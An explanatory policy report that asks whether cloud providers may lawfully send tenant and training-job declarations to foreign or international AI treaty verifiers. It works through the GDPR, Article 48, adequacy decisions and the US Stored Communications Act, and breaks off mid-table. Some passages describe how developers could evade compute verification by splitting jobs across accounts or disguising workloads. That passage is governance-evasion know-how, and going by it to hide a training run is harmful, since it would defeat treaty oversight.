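# Can cloud providers lawfully declare their customers and large computing jobs to foreign or international verifiers?

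## What would a cloud provider declare about its customers, and to whom?

Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Most of their customers run websites, databases or office software. A few rent thousands of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models, and keep them running for weeks or months. Most developers cannot afford to buy that many chips, so they rent them, and the providers hold records of who trains large models, where, and with how many chips.

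An international agreement to limit large-scale AI development would need a way to check that its members comply, and cloud providers' records are an obvious place to look. Arms-control treaties commonly rely on declarations, which are reports that a company or state must make and that inspectors can check against the facts. Under a similar system for cloud computing, a provider would declare its largest tenants (customers that rent computing capacity) and their large jobs, which are computing tasks, usually the training of an AI model, that exceed a threshold in the agreement. The provider would send the declaration to a verifier, which could be a foreign government or an international body.

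Providers could compile most of this today, but it is less clear whether they may lawfully send it abroad. Privacy and communications law, national-security rules and the providers' own contracts restrict who may see a customer's records.

No agreement in force in early October 2026 requires declarations of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for AI agreements. Two would make providers verify who their customers are, and five include some reporting of how the chips are used. Only the proposal by Miotti and colleagues has both. The paper assesses technical feasibility and deliberately leaves aside legal and sovereignty frictions.

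### The chemical precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and also provides for monitoring of the civil chemical industry, because many weapon ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and sets quantities above which a plant must be declared. For phosgene and the other Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

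Suppose a plant makes 300 tonnes of phosgene in a year. National law requires the company to report this to its own government, since the Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, not companies. The national authority, a government office that each member state must designate, compiles such reports and submits them as the state's own declaration to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which handles them under special confidentiality rules. The Secretariat can then send inspectors, because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes a year, the higher threshold above which Schedule 3 sites are open to routine inspection. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), inspectors first tour the site, then draw up a detailed plan, examine the plant and go through its records. The length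 and intensity of the inspection depend on the perceived risk.

A cloud version of a chemical declaration would cover data centres instead of plants and chip-hours instead of tonnes, but chemical declarations have no equivalent of the cloud customer. A chemical company reports what it does with its own chemicals, and when it sells a Schedule 2 chemical within the country, the declaration gives the type of buyer, such as another manufacturer or a trader, but not the buyer's name. A cloud provider's large jobs belong to its customers, so a useful declaration would have to describe another company's activity and perhaps name people who work there. Much of the legal difficulty comes from disclosing this information about others.

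### What the proposals would have providers do

The idea of declaring cloud customers began as a domestic one. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed it from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients. Under their scheme, US providers would check the identity of any customer whose computing approached a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would keep records on all these customers but report to the US government only those that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company on a US restricted list or one with unexplained funding.

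Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that providers also identify what kind of job a customer is running, compare it with what the customer said, and cut off customers who break the rules. They argued that in many cases providers should keep their records private until an authority with legal power asks for them, though regulators might require advance reports of very large training runs. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 included some of these measures for foreign customers. In both papers the main recipient is the US government. A treaty declaration would instead be routine for every job above the threshold and would end up with a foreign government.

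Work on international verification has concentrated on chips and workloads more than on customers. None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list has cloud providers report on their customers. Inspectors would instead compare the chips in a data centre with a declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that states report their data centres and chip counts, and that a central registry record who owns the chips and where they are. Data-centre operators would also keep a register of the jobs they run. The register would help rule out a forbidden training run, because an operator that can account for most of its chip-hours has too few left for one. To test an entry, a verifier could re-run part of the declared job in a data centre that both sides trust.

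*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in a similar way. The verifier first has to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing (thousands of chips for several months) are what the operator says they are, and then that no undeclared uses exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a complete draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so a company's declaration would be one source of evidence among several. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

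These writers all worry about confidentiality, but mostly that of the AI work itself. Baker and colleagues define it as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access. Wasil and colleagues would let inspectors see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to learn what tasks the chips are performing. Scher and Thiergart note that re-running a job could in principle give the verifier only a yes or no, but it requires access to code that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A tenant's name, bank details and owners' identities are a different kind of confidential information, which protecting the model does not keep secret.

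Even a scheme aimed at companies would collect a good deal of personal data. For each beneficial owner and key employee, Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. In discussing customer records, Heim and colleagues argue that frontier AI involves a limited number of companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals while typically placing fewer limits on data about companies. That is true, but it doesn't cover the personal details on Egan and Heim's list.

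### One job, field by field

A hypothetical AI company with 40 employees wants to train a model. It rents 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, for 90 days, because buying them would cost over $300 million. That figure is based on Scher and colleagues, who put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. One of the company's engineers opened the account with the cloud provider in their own name.

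The size of the job follows from four numbers:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100-class chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Jobs run well below that peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a job achieves, called utilisation, is 40% here. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so 10,000 chips would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25, operations.

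This job would far exceed the limits in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. The cluster would pass the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations after about 42 minutes, and the 10^24 threshold for an outright ban before the end of the third day. Much of the early literature drew on a higher figure, 10^26 operations, from a 2023 US executive order. The company would have to run the same cluster for more than nine months to reach it. The threshold therefore determines whether a provider has a handful of tenants to declare or a great many.

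Such estimates are also less precise than they look. Heim and colleagues calculated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the same inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 if each chip's peak is 10^15 operations a second. An H100 also runs roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Two honest providers could therefore declare figures that differ by a factor of two for the same job, unless the agreement fixed the peak rate and the number format.

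The proposals point to roughly the following fields for a declaration.

| Field | In the example | What a verifier would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant name and registration | The 40-person company | Matching jobs that one company runs with several providers |
| Beneficial owners | Anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it | Seeing through shell companies |
| Contact person | The engineer who opened the account | Having someone to question about the job |
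| Payment details | The bank account or card that pays the invoices | Linking accounts that share a payer |
| IP addresses | The network addresses from which staff log in | Establishing which country the users work from |
| Chips | 10,000, H100-class | Calculating the rate of computation |
| Hours | 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours | Calculating the total |
| Site | The data centre that houses the chips | Knowing where to send inspectors |
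| Estimated computation | About 3 × 10^25 operations | Comparing the job with the threshold |

The last four fields would be enough for a verifier who only wanted to know whether a large job took place. The argument for including names is that they help detect evasion. In banking, customers who want to stay below a reporting limit break one payment into many, which is called structuring. Our 40-person company could do the same by spreading its training over 32 accounts at different providers, each just under 10^24 operations. Each provider would see a permitted job, and only someone who could tell that the 32 accounts belonged to one customer would notice the full training run. Heim and colleagues add that a provider should record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer who trains a model in stages, at one provider after another, can be detected by its rate before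 any single total looks suspicious.

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, train on their own hardware and so have no customer to name. Heim and colleagues want internal use counted too, because a company could otherwise escape the rules by classing a job as internal. These declarations look legally simpler, since the company would be disclosing its own affairs, but they are harder to believe because the developer and provider share an interest in a false report.

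### What the provider can see

A provider learns a good deal about a job without opening anything that belongs to the customer. It must know which chips the customer rented, and for how long, to send an invoice. In the example, those billing data show 21.6 million chip-hours, so the job cannot have exceeded about 7.8 × 10^25 operations even at full utilisation. Heim and colleagues call this limit the theoretical compute budget and regard billing data as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

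Getting from the ceiling to an estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations requires either an assumption about utilisation or measurements from the machines. Providers already track power draw and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. These readings also help distinguish training from other uses, which the total alone cannot do. A total of 3 × 10^25 operations might be one large training run, ten smaller ones, or three months of answering users' questions. Training on this scale tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy and constantly communicating with one another, with little outside traffic, whereas a model that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day.

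It is unclear how well this would work in practice. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but the researchers who tested them had generated most of the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware configurations. A 5% error rate would also regularly produce false reports to a verifier, which could have diplomatic consequences. A tenant who wants to hide a training run can slow it down or change its communication pattern to disguise it. This makes training less efficient, but a state-backed developer might accept that.

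A provider can declare its hardware more reliably than its customers' identities. Customers can supply false names and route their connections through other countries, and a provider that rents to a reseller may not know which firm uses the chips. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers check company registers and look into any subletting. These checks seem feasible for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars, and such a company will already have given its bank most of the same documents.

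The provider normally cannot see the tenant's code, training data or finished model. Ordinary encryption makes stored files and network traffic unreadable to anyone without the key. Confidential computing also protects code and data while they are in use, by running the job inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the provider's staff and software cannot read. The H100 has this feature, and when a tenant uses it, the provider cannot tell which model the chips are training or on what data.

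The provider could still declare most of the quantities in the example. It would still have allocated 10,000 chips, metered their power, counted the data crossing its network and collected the rent, and from these it can put an upper limit on the size of the job. It would struggle to make any claim about the nature of the work, such as whether the company trained on biological data. Confidential computing might eventually help, because a tenant could use the same sealed area to prove one particular fact about a job and reveal nothing else. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

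### Content and non-content

What the provider can and cannot see roughly matches the distinction lawyers draw between non-content and content. Content is the code, data and models that a customer stores or processes. Non-content is information about the customer and its use of the service. All nine fields in the table are non-content, and so is the job record. This is the log a provider keeps of a job's chips, duration, location, account and payment, without reading the job's data.

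Detailed machine readings are harder to classify. A monthly total of chip-hours contains no information about a model's design, but second-by-second readings from the chips evidently do, since the classifiers used them to tell ten designs apart. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that analysing some of this metadata could expose details of the customer's data. A declaration limited to totals avoids most of this difficulty but gives the verifier less to check it against. Declaring the purpose of a job raises a different problem, because the provider would be passing on what the tenant told it, possibly in confidence.

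Non-content data can do a lot of harm if the wrong people obtain it. A rival who learned that a 40-person company had just used 3 × 10^25 operations would know roughly how much the company had spent and could guess when its next model was due. A foreign intelligence service would learn the name of an engineer with access to the model.

### Direct and filtered routes

A cloud provider could send its declaration directly to the verifier (the direct route), or it could report to its national authority, which would decide what the verifier sees (the filtered route). The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the filtered route.

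Under the direct route, the verifier receives the record as the provider wrote it and can compare one provider's customers with another's. But the provider is then responsible for sending customer data to a foreign power, and for any resulting liability. Under the filtered route, a government decides what to send. It may have legal powers that a company lacks, and it can remove names or withhold a sensitive job altogether. This filtering is a weakness for the verifier because a state hiding a training run would be editing the evidence about itself, and Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states are the most likely violators. The verifier would need an independent check, such as inspectors who count chips on site.

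Cloud computing also raises the question of which national authority should receive the report, which rarely arises with chemical plants. Suppose our company is in Paris, the chips it uses are in Ireland and the provider is headquartered in Seattle. Under the chemical model, Ireland would declare the job because the chips are there. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for customers in allied countries, providers report to the government of the country where the customer is domiciled, which would be France here, and that this government and Washington exchange some information. The United States could also demand the records from the provider because the provider is an American company. The choice of authority determines which country's law governs the first transfer and whether the records cross a border before any national authority can filter them.

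## Does the GDPR allow tenant records to go to a foreign or international verifier?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that handles information about living people through an office or subsidiary in the EU. In our example, we assume the provider's Irish subsidiary runs the data centre, signs the contract with the Paris company and keeps the account records. The GDPR therefore binds the subsidiary, even though its parent is in Seattle.

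Much of the declaration contains no personal data, so the GDPR does not restrict that part. For names and other personal details, the subsidiary needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data to anyone and a separate ground for transferring it to a country outside the EU or to an international organisation.

### Which fields are personal data?

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A company's name, legal form and contact details are not personal data. This gives the following result for the nine fields in the example.

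| Field | Personal data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant name and registration | No | They identify a company |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | They are individuals, even if they own the company through other firms |
| Contact person | Yes | The record names the engineer |
| Payment details | Sometimes | A card in an employee's name is personal, while the company's bank account is not |
| IP addresses | Usually | The provider can match a login to one staff member's account |
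| Chips, hours, site and estimated computation | No | They describe the company's job |

The answers change if the tenant is a sole trader. A sole trader and their business are legally the same person, so the business name and the chip-hours are both information about an individual. A sole trader is unlikely to rent 10,000 chips for 90 days. But an independent researcher might well reach the lower threshold in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, 10^22 operations, which takes only about 7,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 64 chips running for four and a half days.

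The definition of personal data has no exception for professional life, so it applies even though the engineer opened the account for work. It covers an office email address as well as a home address, although a provider would find it harder to justify sending the home address.

Quantities can also become personal data if the declaration ties them to a person. A figure of 21.6 million chip-hours at an Irish data centre describes a job, but if it is recorded under the engineer's name, it also shows what the engineer was doing for three months. The provider can avoid this by declaring the job under the company's name alone. Replacing the engineer's name with a code is less certain to work, because coded data generally stay personal for anyone who can link the code back to the person. The EU's Court of Justice refined this rule in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

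A field that falls outside the GDPR is not automatically free to leave the EU, because company data have their own protections, including a rule in the EU's Data Act on access by foreign governments.

### Controller or processor

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for a controller and on its instructions. A cloud provider is usually both. It is the controller of its account and billing records because it decides what data it needs to identify customers, collect payment and keep its clusters running. It is a processor of the tenant's content. If the Paris company trains its model on medical records, the company is the controller of those records and the provider is the processor.

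Since a declaration would draw on non-content data, the provider would mostly be acting as a controller. At least under the GDPR, it would not need the tenant's instructions to disclose the engineer's name. But it would need its own legal basis for the disclosure, and it would be liable if that basis was inadequate.

It is less clear whether a provider is a controller or a processor of login records. A provider that keeps them to protect its own network is a controller, but one that stores them so that the tenant can see who used its account is probably a processor. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, covers requests from foreign authorities in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Under the guidelines, a processor that receives such a request must tell the controller without undue delay, unless EU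 or national law forbids this on important grounds of public interest, and should follow the controller's instructions. A processor that sent the records on its own initiative would become a controller for that disclosure and would need a legal basis for it.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also investigate complaints and impose fines, so a provider would be unwise to ignore them.

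### Finding a legal basis

Consent is one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, but it would be a weak one for a provider that wanted to send declarations voluntarily. The engineer would have to consent personally, and a clause in the company's contract with the provider would not be enough. The engineer would also have little choice if refusing meant that their employer lost its chips. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate where the use of the data relates to the exercise of official powers, and treaty verification seems to fit that description.

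The contract with the tenant does not provide a legal basis either. The EDPB takes the view that the wording of the contract basis alone rules it out for answering a foreign authority's request. A third basis, protecting someone's vital interests, does not seem to cover a routine report of a training run, though supporters of an AI agreement might argue that a dangerous model threatens everyone's vital interests. The EDPB's example is an abducted child, and a company should in principle use this basis to protect people other than the data subject only where the disclosure manifestly cannot rest on another one.

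Legitimate interests are a more plausible legal basis. A company may process personal data where it or someone else has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the person concerned do not override it. A provider could argue that preventing a forbidden training run is a weighty interest and that disclosing one engineer's work email is a small intrusion. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interests might support disclosure to a foreign authority in exceptional circumstances. However, in earlier advice on the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data stored abroad, it concluded that the individual's interests would override a company's interest in complying with a foreign law-enforcement request and avoiding punishment.

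Some of the fields face a more specific obstacle. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private business cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store personal data preventively, for possible sharing with law enforcement, when this is unrelated to its own commercial activity. The same reasoning seems to apply to sharing with a verifier, even though a verifier is not necessarily a law-enforcement authority. The provider already needs the engineer's name to manage the account, but unless a law obliges it to collect them, it does not need the birth dates and home addresses of the company's owners, which appear on Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements.

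The two remaining bases are compliance with a legal obligation and performance of a task in the public interest. Either would suit a declaration regime much better, but Article 6(3) requires the obligation or task to be based on EU law or the law of a member state. An American or Chinese statute does not qualify, even if it clearly requires the provider to report. The EU or member state law must also serve a public interest and be proportionate to its aim.

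In principle, a treaty can supply the legal obligation. The EDPB considers legal obligation the appropriate basis where an applicable international agreement allows foreign authorities to make direct requests to companies in the EU. If the agreement permits disclosure without requiring it, the public-interest basis could apply instead, but that basis also needs support in EU or national law. An agreement may fail as a basis if its provisions are too vague, as a clause committing parties to "appropriate transparency about large-scale computing" probably would be. A list of fields, thresholds and recipients would have a good chance of being specific enough. If the agreement followed the chemical model and bound only states, companies would have no duty under it until an implementing law imposed one.

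An implementing law would also help with purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The engineer gave their name to open an account. Whether a later disclosure is compatible with that purpose depends on the link between the two purposes, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Renting chips is not closely linked to international verification modelled on arms control, and exposure to a foreign intelligence service could have serious consequences for the engineer. The GDPR allows incompatible reuse where EU or national law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as national or public security.

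The provider would also have to tell people about the disclosure. Its privacy notice would need to mention the verifier and the transfer, and the provider would normally have to inform the beneficial owners, who may never have dealt with it. This should be manageable, because a declaration regime doesn't depend on secrecy, except where a provider reports a suspicion and a tenant who learned of the report could destroy evidence.

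The data minimisation rule may be more contentious. It lets a provider disclose only the personal data that the purpose requires, and a company registration number would often show that a customer had split a job between accounts just as well as a person's name would. Lawmakers would need a specific reason for each field of personal data they added.

### What Article 48 does to a foreign order

Suppose the US Commerce Department ordered the Irish subsidiary to declare the job. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or administrative authority's order that a company hand over personal data can have legal effect in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement in force between the requesting country and the EU or a member state.

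The EDPB reads Article 48 broadly, as covering any official request from a foreign authority, whatever the authority calls it and for any purpose from financial supervision to national security. It is less clear whether the article covers a standing duty to report every large job, which is a general rule and not a request to one company. The EDPB's broad reading suggests that it does. The answer makes little difference to the provider, because even an unsolicited declaration would be a transfer and would have to meet both conditions.

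Under Article 48, a foreign government's order to disclose data has no legal force of its own in the EU, so a provider cannot use the order to justify the disclosure. The provider may still comply if it has a legal basis and a transfer ground from elsewhere in the GDPR, because Article 48 leaves other grounds for transfer intact.

If an agreement provides only for cooperation between public authorities, the EDPB expects a company contacted by a foreign authority to refer that authority to the competent national one. A treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would be such an agreement. The Irish subsidiary would then normally have to turn away a verifier that contacted it directly, even though Ireland had joined the treaty.

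An American verifier might bypass the subsidiary and demand the records from the parent in Seattle. The EDPB treats this as outside Article 48, because the request goes to a company in the requesting country. If the parent then has to get the records from the Irish subsidiary, that is itself a transfer and needs both a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. The EU is in a weaker position if the records are already in Seattle for ordinary business reasons, because the parent can then produce them without asking the Irish subsidiary.

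### Is an international inspectorate a "third country" authority?

Article 48 refers to the courts and authorities of a "third country", meaning a country outside the EU and its closest associates. Elsewhere, the same chapter of the GDPR refers to "third countries or international organisations", so the drafters evidently could have included international bodies in Article 48 but did not. The EDPB takes Article 48's terms to mean a public body in a third country, which also fits the reading that international bodies are excluded.

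The GDPR defines an international organisation as one governed by public international law, or any other body that two or more countries set up by agreement. An inspectorate created by a treaty between the United States and China alone would therefore qualify. Read literally, Article 48 would not cover its requests.

The argument the other way is that the provision exists to protect people in the EU from the extraterritorial reach of foreign laws, and a body that two foreign powers set up and staff could have much the same reach. A court might be reluctant to let those powers do together what neither could do alone. The argument is much weaker if the EU or Ireland has joined the treaty, because nobody would then be imposing a foreign rule on them.

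Even if an inspectorate won this point, its request would create no obligation in EU law unless the treaty and its implementing law did so. The GDPR's rules on transfers also apply to international organisations as fully as to foreign states, even if the organisation has its headquarters in the EU.

### Adequacy and the patent precedent

The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country or international organisation protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation, though they still need a legal basis for sharing it.

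Sending tenant records to a British verifier would be relatively easy to justify, because the Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom in December 2025, as EUbusiness reported in *EU renews decisions on free and safe flow of personal data* (2025). The decisions run until 2031, according to Digital Watch's *EU renews UK data adequacy decisions until 2031*. China has no adequacy decision. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covered only companies that certified under a privacy framework, so it does not cover sending data straight to a US government agency.

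There is one precedent for international bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) found that the European Patent Organisation (EPO), which grants patents valid in its member states, protects personal data adequately. According to the EPO, it is the first international organisation to obtain such a decision. German companies now rely on the decision to send personal data to the EPO's seat in Munich, because the GDPR's transfer rules cover international organisations even inside the EU. An international AI inspectorate in The Hague or Vienna would therefore also need a transfer ground.

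The patent office also handles data much like what a tenant declaration with all nine fields would contain. A patent application can include the names, addresses and nationalities of applicants, the names of inventors and financial information about whoever pays the fees. The type of data is therefore no reason to think adequacy is impossible for an inspectorate.

To reach its finding, the European Commission examined the EPO's binding rules, which largely copy the EU's own. A data protection officer audits the EPO, and a board of three outside experts hears complaints. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to arbitration in The Hague. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration appoints the arbitrator, and the EPO pays the arbitrator's fees. Arbitration matters because the EPO's legal immunities would otherwise make it hard to hold to account.

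An AI inspectorate could copy all of this, but it would have more trouble with the rules on sharing data with member states. The EPO must be able to show that each transmission to a national authority is necessary and proportionate. When the Commission accepted this arrangement, it noted that all 39 member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and to the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The United States and China, the two countries that a serious AI agreement would most need, are parties to neither. An inspectorate would have a weak claim to adequacy if it passed engineers' names to either country, and a stronger one if it told members only whether a job complied.

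Adequacy is also easier to lose than a treaty right. The Commission must review the EPO decision at least every four years and can suspend it. An individual can also complain to a national data protection authority. If the authority doubts the decision is valid, it must be able to raise this before a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court invalidated two decisions on the United States after complaints by one Austrian, Max Schrems. A complaint by an engineer who objects to appearing in declarations could therefore, after some years, interrupt the personal data transfers that a verification system relies on.

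### An agreement with its own safeguards

Where there is no adequacy decision, Article 46(2)(a) permits transfers under a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities. The instrument could be the AI treaty itself or a separate data protection agreement. Such agreements usually cover data exchanges between authorities, but the EDPB accepts that they may also cover direct cooperation between a private company and a foreign authority. It is therefore legally possible for a cloud provider to send tenant records directly to the verifier under such an instrument.

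Such agreements are also rare. The EDPB was not aware of many, and its one example was a protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. The protocol had not entered into force when the guidelines appeared in June 2025. It covers electronic evidence in criminal cases, where governments have cooperated for decades.

The safeguards must give people protection essentially equivalent to what they have in the EU. The requirements include rights that individuals can enforce, limits on onward sharing, and independent supervision and redress. For an AI treaty, the hardest requirement to meet would be limiting onward sharing inside the receiving government. The United States would have to promise, and convince the EU, that data from a declaration would not spread freely among US intelligence agencies. China would have to make the same promise, and independent redress against its security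 services is hard to imagine. A treaty that confined personal data to the inspectorate would avoid much of this problem.

### The public-interest exception

A provider without either of these grounds can turn to the exceptions, or derogations, in Article 49. The relevant one, Article 49(1)(d), allows a transfer that is necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU law, or the law of the member state to which the controller is subject, must recognise that interest, according to the *Article 49 derogations summary table with examples* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A foreign government's view that AI training threatens its security would not be enough. If the EU had itself joined an agreement to limit AI development, a provider could easily show that EU law recognised the interest.

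The Article 49 derogations are difficult to rely on for repeated transfers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) say that companies must interpret the derogations restrictively, so that the exception does not become the rule. Some derogations are available only for occasional transfers. The public-interest derogation has no such express limit, but the EDPB says it must still be an exception. The EDPB regards regular transfers within a stable relationship between a sender and a recipient as systematic. A declaration regime in which the provider reports every large job to the same verifier would closely fit that description.

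A provider's argument that its declarations are small might work for a short trial of a verification system, but it would be a poor foundation for a permanent one. The IAPP's summary advises against transfers that take place "on a large scale and in a systematic manner", and a monthly report naming five engineers is systematic without being large. But the examples of public-interest transfers in recital 112 of the GDPR are exchanges between competition, tax, customs and financial authorities, and between public health or social security services, and none involves a private company reporting its customers to a foreign government.

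The derogation is more likely to apply in an emergency. Suppose the provider noticed that the Paris company was about to finish a run the treaty banned, and an inspector needed to contact the engineer that day. The transfer would respond to an unforeseen event, and the inspector would clearly need that engineer's name. The transfer would still need a legal basis under Article 6, and legitimate interests might just be enough.

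Explicit consent is also a derogation, but it works no better here than as a legal basis. The EDPB requires it to be specific to the transfer and given after the person has learned of the risks, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A verification system that relied on consent would be unreliable, because it would lose a field whenever an engineer changed their mind.

### Does national security take declarations outside EU law?

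A government might try to avoid all these rules by treating AI verification as a matter of national security. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Privacy International* (C-623/17) in October 2020. The United Kingdom had required telecommunications companies to pass data about their users' communications to its security and intelligence agencies in bulk. It argued that EU law did not apply because the agencies needed the data for national security. The Court distinguished the state's activities, which the relevant directive excludes, from those of communications providers, which the directive regulates (EU Law Analysis, 2020). A duty on providers to retain or hand over data concerns the providers' activities,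 so EU law applies whatever the state's purpose.

The case concerned communications providers under the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law on the confidentiality of communications. A company that rents out chips is not obviously a communications provider, so the judgment does not directly settle our question. But the GDPR covers controllers in every industry, and its Article 23 lets lawmakers restrict people's data rights to protect national security. That provision would be largely unnecessary if companies' disclosures for national security were already outside the GDPR. The Irish subsidiary therefore probably remains bound by the GDPR even if Ireland labels the whole programme "national security".

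In the judgment, the Court objected to general and indiscriminate transmission, which affected practically everyone who used a phone. Declarations limited to a few hundred very large jobs would be far more selective, so a court would have reason to treat them more leniently.

The GDPR may not apply when a government forwards declarations to a foreign verifier for national security purposes. The EDPB notes that authorities usually exchange law enforcement and national security data among themselves, and that these transfers fall outside the GDPR. This does not exempt a provider that sends declarations to a foreign verifier itself.

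### The risk to the provider

A provider that disclosed personal data without a legal basis or a transfer ground could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €4 billion. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which would probably lead the case in our example, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers to the United States. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly over transfers to China. Both companies challenged the decisions.

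Those cases involved vast numbers of users' data. Fines must be proportionate, so one for sending a single engineer's name would be far smaller. An order to stop the transfers might damage an AI agreement more than a fine, because the provider would have to break either EU law or its duty to the verifier.

### The direct route with and without an EU law

Without an implementing law in the EU, the Irish subsidiary could send only part of the declaration in our example directly to a verifier. The GDPR would not prevent it from reporting the company's name and registration, or the size and site of the job. But it could not lawfully send the engineer's name, the beneficial owners' details or the staff's IP addresses routinely, even to a British verifier, because an adequacy decision permits the transfer abroad but does not provide a legal basis for the disclosure itself. The subsidiary might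 persuade a regulator that legitimate interests justified sending Britain a work contact, but a treaty should not depend on each provider winning that argument.

An implementing law would provide the legal basis and settle most of the doubts about purpose and notice, if it specified the data fields and justified each one. An Irish statute could do this for providers subject to Irish law, but it could not waive the GDPR's transfer rules, which take precedence over national law. The EU could write a special transfer rule for AI declarations, but that rule would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice applied this requirement in 2017, when it objected to a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger records (Opinion 1/15).

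With such a law in place, whether a transfer was lawful would depend largely on who received the data. The Irish subsidiary could probably send the personal fields to a British verifier, or to an inspectorate with an adequacy decision like the EPO's. It could send a verifier in Washington or Beijing only company names and quantities until that verifier's government accepted binding safeguards that European courts found credible.

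## Does the US Stored Communications Act allow a provider to hand over customer records?

The provider in our example is headquartered in Seattle, and we assume the parent company keeps copies of the Irish subsidiary's account and billing records there. US law governs what the parent may do with those copies, in addition to any EU restrictions that still apply to them. The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect information that customers leave with communications and computing companies.

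The Act apparently allows a provider to send a customer's records to a foreign government or an international inspectorate, even though it bars the provider from volunteering the same records to the US government.

### What the Act covers

The disclosure rules apply to two types of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, carries messages. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or ..." over a communications network. When the Act passed in 1986, that meant companies that processed other firms' records on distant mainframes. A company that rents out AI chips over the internet also fits this definition if it serves "the public", which is doubtful for some very large clusters.

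A remote computing provider may not knowingly divulge content to anyone, inside or outside government, unless an exception applies. The Paris company's code, training data and model would normally be content, because the company uploads them and the provider holds them only to store and process them. The exceptions include the customer's consent. A verifier that wanted to re-run part of a job, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would therefore have to get the code from the customer or with the customer's consent.

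The rule for customer records is narrower. Section 2702(a)(3) of the U.S. Code bars a provider from knowingly divulging a record or other information about a customer to a "governmental entity". All nine fields in our declaration are such information. But section 2711(4) defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision such as a county, so the term does not cover a French ministry, a Chinese regulator or an inspectorate in Vienna.

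The Act makes exceptions to the ban. A provider may disclose records with the customer's consent, in response to a warrant or other legal process, or where disclosure is necessarily incident to running the service or protecting the provider's property. It may also disclose them to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Finally, section 2702(c)(6) permits disclosure to "any person other than a governmental entity".

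The rules combine as follows.

| Recipient | Content | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, state or local agency | Legal process, consent or another exception | Legal process, consent or another exception |
| Foreign government | Consent, an order under a certified agreement, or another exception | No ban in the text |
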